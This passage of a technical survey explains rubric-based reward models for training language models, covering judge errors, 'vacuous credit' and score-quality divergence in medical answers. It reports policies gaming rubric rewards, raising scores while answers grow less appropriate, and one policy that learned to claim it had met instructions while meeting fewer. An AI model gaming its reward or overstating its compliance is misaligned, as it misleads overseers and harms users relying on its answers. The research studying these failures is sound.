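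The theorem shows that there is a goal the criteria miss, but not that anyone has that goal, so it implies little about any particular rubric. It also applies to instance-specific rubrics, so it doesn't favour them over fixed ones. If a generator writes ten criteria for every prompt, the ten marks are still ten functions of the prompt and response. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of their use in practice. The summary by Chen and colleagues, cited earlier, is broader than what the theorem proves.

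The practical evidence for CARMO, which writes new criteria for each prompt, is modest. The team had GPT-4 Turbo relabel UltraFeedback this way and trained policies on the labels with direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 16.9% with the original labels to 19.3% for a Llama 3 policy, and from 16.6% to 18.0% for a Mistral policy. The policies learned from a fixed set of responses, so they had little opportunity to find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

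### Errors among the best responses

Since every rubric has gaps, it helps to know which errors do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best responses matter most. They assume that true quality and the reward model's scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the original policy's responses, so that errors change only the order. If q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u, the trained policy's average quality is

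∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

This is a weighted average in which the weight grows exponentially with the score. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%. On this scale, average quality also equals the trained policy's win rate against the original policy.

Applying the formula to three invented reward models, again with β = 0.1, shows why preference accuracy can mislead:

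| Reward model's ranking | Preference accuracy | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 100% | 90% |
| Worse half of responses in reverse order | 75% | 90% |
| Better half of responses in reverse order | 75% | 60% |

The two faulty models are equally accurate on random pairs, but only the one that misjudges good responses harms the policy. As the penalty weakens, the policy's win rate falls towards 50%, which is no better than before training.

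The derivation assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it leaves out common errors such as length bias. The formula also describes the ideal end point of training, which a real run may not reach.

Making a rubric better at distinguishing among the best responses requires examples of excellent responses. An untrained policy rarely writes any, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. A judge used it to score the stronger models' responses, and GPT-4.1 then compared the two best and added or sharpened criteria to capture the difference. When this step is repeated, GPT-4.1 compares better and better responses. For the ibuprofen question, two responses might tie because both meet all four criteria. If only one lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care, adding a criterion for those signs would break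 the tie.

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO against each version of the rubrics, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The win rates in the table are against Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model built on the same base. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy on good responses |
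|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

The accuracies are below 50% because ties count as errors. On pairs from the much weaker base model, refinement raised accuracy only from 66.2% to 69.8%, so most of the improvement was among good responses, as intended. The last two rows fit the theory less well because drawing on several models produced better policies but slightly lower accuracy on good responses.

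GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that the rubric writer and the evaluator wouldn't disagree. The win rates therefore measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria, are better evidence of medical quality.

In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer but eventually declined too.

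### Credit for content that isn't there

Refining a rubric does not help if the judge misapplies it. *MetaRubric* calls it "vacuous credit" when a judge gives a high mark on a criterion to a response that lacks the required information or action. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

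One such mistake can reverse which response training favors. In a GRPO group of only A and B, correct marks give A 0.73 and B 0.55, so training makes A more likely. If the judge wrongly credits B with a bleeding warning, B's score rises to 1.00, A falls below the group average, and training makes A less likely.

To measure the problem, the researchers took 1,000 responses that the judge had marked as meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 edit each in two ways. One edit removed everything that satisfied the criterion but kept general statements. The other, a control, removed general statements but kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases after the required content was removed, compared with 93.1% in the control. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having removed all the relevant content, but the small gap for GPT-4o-mini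 suggests that its marks depended only weakly on that content.

The effect also appeared in training. When Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench conversations with rewards from either judge, its reward rose while its score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed.

*MetaRubric*'s correction has the judge give each criterion three marks from 0 to 1, for whether the response fulfils the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest mark becomes the score for that criterion. If the judge gives B's supposed bleeding warning 0.9 for fulfilment but 0 for content, B gets no credit for it. A further limit prevents a response from earning a high total if it makes unsupported claims elsewhere.

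The full method also revises the rubric and its weights during training, and gives an extra reward when a small model can answer factual questions from the response. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with known answers. The middle column gives the best result among three newer variants of GRPO.

| Policy | Ordinary GRPO | Best GRPO variant | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
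| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The full method beats ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but it beats the best variant by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. On the hardest HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy score was 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with the full method. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, about half of that gain. The same judge gives all three marks, so a response that misleads it on one may mislead it on the others.

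A new policy trained with only the final revised rubric scored 9.0, lower than one trained with ordinary GRPO and the original rubric. Criteria revised to catch the mistakes one policy makes late in training may not suit a policy that is just starting.

### When the rubric score and quality diverge

A policy can also raise its score without giving better answers, even when every mark is correct, because a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for failing a crucial one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this effect in medicine. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each HealthBench conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but caused the drop in appropriateness described earlier, from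 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, so its errors could have influenced the result. Overall, it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, but its agreement was clearly worse on complex responses. Still, when it compared medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

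A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a decline in appropriateness of 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The share of the physicians' criteria on which this judge passed the response and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. Part of the divergence may therefore come from credit given wrongly, which a developer who evaluates with a judge from the same family as the training judge would largely miss.

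The divergence varies by domain. In a comparison of four domains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored responses on whether they addressed the main request first, suited the user, left out unhelpful material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change in points from the untrained policy, averaged over three training runs.

| Domain | Weighted sum | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|
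| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. In medicine, merely naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. In science, where the criteria require actual derivations, naming an item did not raise the reward, but adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised it by 10.8 points. Such material also raised the reward in writing, so this effect does not explain why writing improved.

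The grouped (protocol-level) rubrics described earlier changed the incentives before any training. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to a medical answer did not lower the reward under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points under the grouped rubrics. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points instead of 7.3. After training with the grouped rubrics, coverage was 35.0, higher than with the weighted sum, and appropriateness was 36.8. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness of 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with the grouped rubrics.

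Answer length did not explain the drop in appropriateness, which was still 27.1 when the answers were made 42% shorter. A strong penalty for moving away from the original policy restored most of the lost appropriateness, but largely by preventing the policy from learning. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness to 34.9, and asking the judge for one overall rating raised it to 36.7. In science, however, changing only how the criteria were combined recovered little, and most of the improvement required rewriting them.

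Missing criteria also contributed. Adding a criterion on answering the question and staying within its scope raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, nearly as much as regrouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the grouped rubric. The new criterion resembles the physicians' own, so some improvement was to be expected, but coverage did not fall in either case. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified, which appears to be part of the explanation here too.

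### From prompted judges to trained reward models

The rewards in the GRPO experiments above came from prompted judges. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 5,000 responses from the current policy and 5,000 from stronger models, and found that the responses from stronger models did not help it guide the policy. They note that other teams have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million samples. This favours a rubric over a scalar reward model in specialised fields with few examples.

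The mathematical results carry over most directly, since they do not depend on how a model produces its scores. The theorem in *CARMO* applies to models that score a response by adding up a few fixed outputs with fixed weights, such as the one trained on HelpSteer2. The argument about the best responses applies to any reward model whose errors roughly match its assumptions.

The aggregation problem should also carry over wherever developers add up a trained judge's scores. A scalar reward model that learned to reproduce weighted rubric totals has learned the same trade-offs, even though it doesn't add up scores explicitly. A model trained only on which response won may be less affected, because those labels don't give partial credit for qualities such as plain language.

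Vacuous credit is harder to predict. A trained judge can inherit it from a teacher's labels, just as it can inherit a preference for the teacher's style. But training can also counter it, as CROME's one-attribute pairs do by teaching a reward model to detect the kind of deletion that GPT-4o-mini mostly missed. The deletion test covered two particular judges, and its results are not estimates for trained models. Trained judges can still fail in similar ways. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM learned to claim that it had met its instructions while meeting fewer of them.

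Once a policy has learned to exploit a conventional reward model, the standard remedy is to collect new human preferences on the policy's current responses and use them to update the reward model. Zhang and colleagues describe this process as costly and slow.
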